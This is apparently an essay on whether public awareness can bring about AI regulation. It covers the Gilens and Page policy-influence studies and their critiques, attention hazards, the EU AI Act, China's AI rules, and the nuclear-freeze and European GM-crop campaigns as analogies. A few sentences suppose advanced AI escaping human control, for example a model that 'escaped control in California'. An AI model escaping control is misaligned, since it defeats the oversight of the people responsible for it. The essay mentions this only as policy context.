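Gilens and Page found that ordinary citizens' support predicted policy well when tested alone, but predicted almost nothing when tested alongside the preferences of affluent citizens and interest groups. They concluded that ordinary people often get the policies they want, but only because affluent people want them too.

Ordinary and affluent citizens agreed so often that it is hard to separate their influence. Bashir (2015) reports that the correlation between their preferences was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. He simulated data in which ordinary citizens' true coefficient was about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. Gilens and Page's method still estimated it as essentially zero in over 20 percent of trials. Gilens and Page published a response to his paper.

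Counting wins and losses gives a less dramatic picture. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the rich win* that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on more than 90 percent of the proposals. According to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*, the two groups disagreed on 185, and the middle class got its way on 87 of those, or 47 percent. That win rate doesn't prove influence either, because a group can win by luck or because somebody powerful shares its view.

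In the latest critique, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) objects to Gilens's earlier practice of examining only proposals on which two income groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. This can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data. The invented numbers below show how.

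| Proposal | Support among poor people | Support among affluent people | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 35% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 55% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| D | 80% | 65% | 40% |

Affluent people like proposals A and B more than poor people do, and poor people like C and D more. Within each pair, 20 points more support from either group goes with a 10-point higher chance of adoption, so policy follows both groups equally. But when lines are fitted to all four proposals, the chance of adoption rises with affluent people's support and falls slightly with poor people's support. A researcher who looked only at those lines would conclude that the government ignores poor people.

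Enns thinks the income groups are too alike to separate with these data, so he treats the public as a whole. In his model, the coefficient was 3.11 for public support, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The difference between the public and business was not statistically significant. On this evidence, the public probably does influence American policy, but so do organised interests, and the claim that voters have no influence is unproven.

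Neither side's results suggest that popularity is enough for a proposal to succeed. According to Bashir, when at least 80 percent of median-income Americans favoured a change, the government made it only 47 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the affluent. Large majorities in favour of AI regulation are therefore a poor guide to whether it will pass.

This research also provides little evidence about awareness. It measures what people wanted but not how much they cared, and it leaves out every proposal too obscure for a pollster to ask about. A researcher could test Culpepper's theory by measuring the salience (S) of each proposal and adding two terms to the model, β₄S and β₅(C × S). If attention gives voters more influence over business, β₅ should be positive, meaning that public support has more effect on policy when people are watching the issue.

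### Objections and replies

Public attention may fade before it has produced anything, as Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts. Campaigners can reply that a short burst is enough if it leaves behind a law or an agency, since the government activity that Peters and Hogwood counted stayed above its earlier level after the peaks. But an agency may write the details of a new law after the public has lost interest, which returns the subject to quiet politics. A short burst is most likely to be enough when the rules are specific from the start or a permanent organisation watches over them.

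Public pressure may also produce rules on the wrong thing. In Democracy Paradox's *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), a podcast interview from June, Culpepper said of his current survey of Americans, "boy, do people hate data centers". Five months later, voters restricted them in dozens of places. Such limits could slow the development of advanced AI, which needs enormous amounts of computing power, but a company that can't build in one county can usually build in another, and a ban on construction doesn't make anyone test a model. A stronger argument for public pressure is that legislators who have learned to fear voters over data centres may listen to them on safety too, though nobody has yet shown that they do.

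If Yglesias and Bazelon are right, publicity could lose a safety bill votes, because each party has less reason to help the other with a famous issue than with an obscure one. Culpepper and Taeku Lee see corporate scandals as an exception. In their 2026 book, as Karpf describes it in *Book review billionaire backlash*, they argue that scandals can lead to major political change, particularly when they don't fit the existing division between parties. Such scandals can activate what political scientists call latent opinion, views that people already hold but that other issues have crowded out. AI still cuts across party lines to some extent, since majorities of both Democrats and Republicans favour stricter regulation. That could change if mainly Democrats come to attack AI companies.

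Telling people how powerful AI is might encourage some of them to build it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "attention hazard" in 2011 for cases in which drawing attention to an idea increases risk, even if the idea is already public. For example, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote in a 1999 memo that the group had become interested in chemical and biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

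There is some evidence that warnings about AI have encouraged people to build it. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AI, had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, but he was well placed to know why he and others founded OpenAI.

The risk that campaigners will prompt governments to race is probably smaller now, because the leaders of the United States and China already know that AI matters. It also depends on what people believe about AI. Amadori and colleagues, one of whom runs ControlAI, distinguish people who expect superintelligence to give its owner control of the world from people who expect it to escape control and destroy humanity. Both groups expect AI to become extremely powerful. A government that hears only about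 that power has a reason to race, but one that also expects to lose control of AI does not. Campaigners can stress both the power and the danger, but they can't ensure that their audience believes in both.

Voters also can't write technical rules. Few could say whether a safety law should cover models that take 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations to train. Culpepper agrees but says they don't have to. In the reforms he and Lee studied, public outrage put pressure on politicians, and policy entrepreneurs who had promoted a solution for years then got it passed. This answers the objection, but it means the outcome depends on who has a draft ready, which after an AI disaster could be a safety researcher or a company's lawyer.

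Another objection is that some governments don't answer to voters. An American movement can't vote out China's leaders, and a treaty to halt superintelligence would need China's agreement. Campaigners reply that Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear losing control of AI. Enns also cites research showing that even authoritarian governments take public opinion into account. China's AI rules partly support that reply.

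### Rules that came before mass attention

The EU's AI Act shows that governments can regulate AI without many people demanding it. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, building on the work of an expert group appointed in 2018 and a white paper published in 2020. When the Commission consulted the public on the white paper, it received 1,215 responses, and only 406 came from individuals, in a union of about 450 million people. It still proposed a binding law that would ban some uses of AI, require checks on others and impose large fines.

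But the EU's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and had no separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. National governments were discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, but the strict duties came afterwards. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on the most capable models with codes of conduct, which the French start-up Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha also favoured. Negotiators agreed on binding duties the following month. The final law, adopted in 2024, presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

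Publicity about ChatGPT may have tipped that last decision. But European voters were hardly demanding the duties, since AI ranked low among people's worries in France, Germany and Poland even in 2025. Officials had tried ChatGPT themselves and could add a chapter to a bill already in progress. The EU also has few leading AI developers, so foreign companies bear most of the cost. The AI Act is good evidence that strong rules for advanced AI don't require AI to be a major public concern, at least where there is little industry to protect. It is weaker evidence about the United States, where the leading companies are based.

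China also acted early. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and its rules on deepfakes in January 2023. In August 2023 it began requiring security assessments and registration for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The officials who made these binding rules did not have to win elections. But the rules are mainly meant to control information, and the 2023 measures don't apply to models that developers don't offer to the public. A Chinese company can therefore train a very powerful system without being subject to those measures, so the rules don't fully count as strong rules for advanced AI.

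Even in China, press coverage seems to have influenced one provision of the rules on recommendation algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long report on food-delivery riders who broke traffic laws to meet deadlines set by an algorithm. The report spread widely online, and the rules later included a duty to protect such workers. The state could have ignored the outcry, but the riders' complaint didn't threaten the Communist Party, and the state gave up little by making a concession.

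### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze shows what mass attention can achieve against a determined government. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote an appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The demand was simple enough to put on a ballot, and about 160 Vermont towns endorsed it in March 1982. That June, up to a million people demonstrated in New York. By the end of the year, voters in nine of the ten states that held a referendum had approved a freeze.

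The House of Representatives responded by passing a non-binding nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected a similar measure in October. President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze throughout, and neither superpower ever froze its arsenal. New American missiles arrived in Europe in November 1983 despite huge protests there.

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, which shows a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Surveys before and after the broadcast found little change in views on arms policy, perhaps because most viewers already feared nuclear war. The film may have mattered more to Reagan, who saw it in October and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". But he concluded that the country had to do everything it could both to deter the Soviet Union and to prevent a nuclear war, so the film didn't persuade him to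 support a nuclear freeze.

Reagan took a more conciliatory tone towards Moscow in January 1984, and he won 49 states that November. The historian Lawrence Wittner credits the peace movement with pushing him towards negotiation. Other explanations include Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons and a war scare over a NATO exercise in November 1983. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty under which their countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. By then the freeze movement had shrunk and most of the public had lost interest, as Downs would have predicted.

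The movement probably made it harder for Reagan to refuse talks, but the treaty also needed a Soviet leader who wanted one, a president whom conservatives trusted, and inspectors who could check that the missiles were gone. The case refutes the sufficiency claim, because a frightened and organised public did not get what it asked for. It is compatible with the tipping claim, though we cannot know whether the treaty would have been signed without the protests.

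An AI freeze would be harder than a nuclear freeze. Governments owned the missiles, whereas private companies own advanced AI and millions of customers find it useful. Satellites could count missile silos, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted that way. Inspectors could monitor large data centres, though they would also need to know what the computers were doing. AI campaigners also lack the wartime memories that Trippenbach and colleagues think helped the movement against nuclear weapons. One advantage for campaigners is that the AI technology they fear most doesn't exist yet, so nobody would have to give it up.

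### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops got much more of what they wanted. American GM soybeans began arriving in Europe in late 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that beef from cattle with "mad cow" disease had probably killed people. Officials had said for years that the beef was safe, so the public put little trust in their assurances about GM food. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the imports, and British newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein foods".

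Most large British supermarkets acted before the law changed. By mid-1999, they had removed GM ingredients from their own brands or promised to. They could switch suppliers cheaply, and shoppers who saw no benefit in GM soy didn't miss it. That June, five national governments said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved no new GM crops from October 1998 to May 2004.

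From 2004, binding European Union rules made food sellers label any product with an ingredient that was more than 0.9 percent genetically modified (GM). A 2015 law let member countries ban cultivation on their own land, and more than half did. The United States, Canada and Argentina had gone to the World Trade Organization to challenge the EU's delay in approvals, and they largely won in 2006, but European farmers still grow hardly any GM crops.

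Existing law gave public opposition to GM crops in Europe a large advantage. Anyone who wanted to sell a new GM crop already needed EU approval, so opponents only had to stop officials from granting it. National governments could block approval in Brussels, and few European farmers or companies stood to lose much. In most of the United States, an AI developer needs no approval to release a model, so campaigners have to persuade a legislature to pass a new law. Governments tend to leave things as they are, a pattern that is clear in Gilens and Page's data. This tendency helped opponents of GM crops but hinders opponents of advanced AI.

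The European rules also left a large gap where the public paid less attention. Europe went on importing millions of tonnes of GM soy for animal feed, and sellers don't have to label the resulting meat, milk and eggs as coming from GM-fed animals. People had objected to GM food and crops, but knew less about the feed. Similarly, a data centre is visible enough for people to notice and reject, while a model running inside a company's own offices is easy to overlook.

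The GM case also shows that public pressure can produce strong rules whether or not the danger is real. Major scientific reviews have found no evidence that approved GM foods are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones, so Europe's strictest measures may have prevented little harm while discouraging useful research. AI safety advocates who admire those measures therefore still need good evidence that AI is dangerous. Europe could keep GM crops out of its own fields whatever American farmers planted, but banning the sale of a dangerous AI model in Europe might not protect Europeans if the model escaped control in California.

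### When awareness would matter most

Public awareness is most likely to change a decision that is already close. California's SB 1047 may have been such a case, because it needed only the governor's signature. If many Democrats in the state had ranked AI among their main concerns, his veto would have been riskier. General worry about AI would have made less difference, because he could have publicly shared that worry and still vetoed the bill.

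Voters have more influence over a rule that a legislator can explain in a sentence, such as a duty to let outsiders test a model before its release, than over a definition in an annex. They also have more influence when supporters in both parties want the rule and some developers can accept it. Campaigners might do well to ask first for a law that requires approval before release, if they can get one. When attention later returned, the public would then only have to stop a bad decision, as it did with GM crops.

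A visible incident would help most if investigators quickly found out who was responsible and a proposal was ready. Culpepper can imagine an AI scandal larger than any he has studied, such as attackers using AI to shut down hospitals. But he worries that billionaires own many of the outlets that would have to report it, and that attention gives voters power only if they get the same news. If half the country heard that a company had been reckless and the other half heard that it had been the victim of Chinese hackers, the incident could lead to opposite demands.

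Public awareness can help least with an international halt to superintelligence development, the policy Yudkowsky and Soares most want. American voters could elect a president willing to negotiate a halt, but it would also need inspectors and a willing government in Beijing, which those voters could not provide. The nuclear freeze movement likewise could not bring a willing negotiating partner like Gorbachev to power in Moscow.
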